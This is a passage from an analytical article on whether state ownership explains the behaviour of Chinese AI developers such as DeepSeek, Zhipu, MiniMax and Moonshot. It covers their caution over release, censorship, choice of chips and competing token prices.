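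One of these companies is listed and has many state-linked investors, while the other is private and still moving its ownership onshore. Both had a model that had become much better at hacking, at a time when foreign governments and rivals were paying attention, and this explains their caution better than ownership does. Their caution had limits. A two-week delay gives defenders only a short head start, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

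### Censorship, chips and competition

Censorship at DeepSeek didn't require state shareholders. CAISI reported censorship in DeepSeek's models in September 2025, when Liang and his colleagues still owned the whole company. All four developers also face the same official chatbot tests, which include political questions.

Ownership might still have an effect that the law makes hard to see. If every company has to censor heavily at home, differences between them are more likely to appear in downloadable models and overseas apps, where the mainland rules for public chatbots leave developers more choice. Testing whether Zhipu's state-linked investors matter would require putting the same political questions to all four developers' models, in several languages, outside China, which the government evaluations above don't do.

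State ownership also can't explain why DeepSeek tuned V4 for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, because the company released the model in April, before the national AI fund became a shareholder. Officials may have encouraged the choice in other ways, but American export controls are a more obvious reason, since they limit the supply of foreign chips to every Chinese developer. Zhipu has even less choice because it is on the Entity List.

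Ownership could matter more for access to computing power in the future. China Mobile and China Telecom both run cloud businesses and have now invested in DeepSeek. If they offered DeepSeek scarce chips on better terms than its rivals get, their investment would change what it can build, even though they have no voting rights.

Competition narrows the differences further. In Huxiu's November comparison of prices for short requests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost 1 yuan per million tokens of new input and 4 yuan for output outside peak hours. MiniMax charged the same for M3.1-Flash, and Zhipu charged 0.8 and 2.8 yuan for GLM-5.3-Flash. Moonshot's flagship, K3.1 Pro, cost 13 and 68 yuan, but it competes with more capable models. Customers can send easy work to whichever small model is cheapest and hard work to a better one, so DeepSeek, whoever owns it, has to keep improving its models to win the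 more valuable work.
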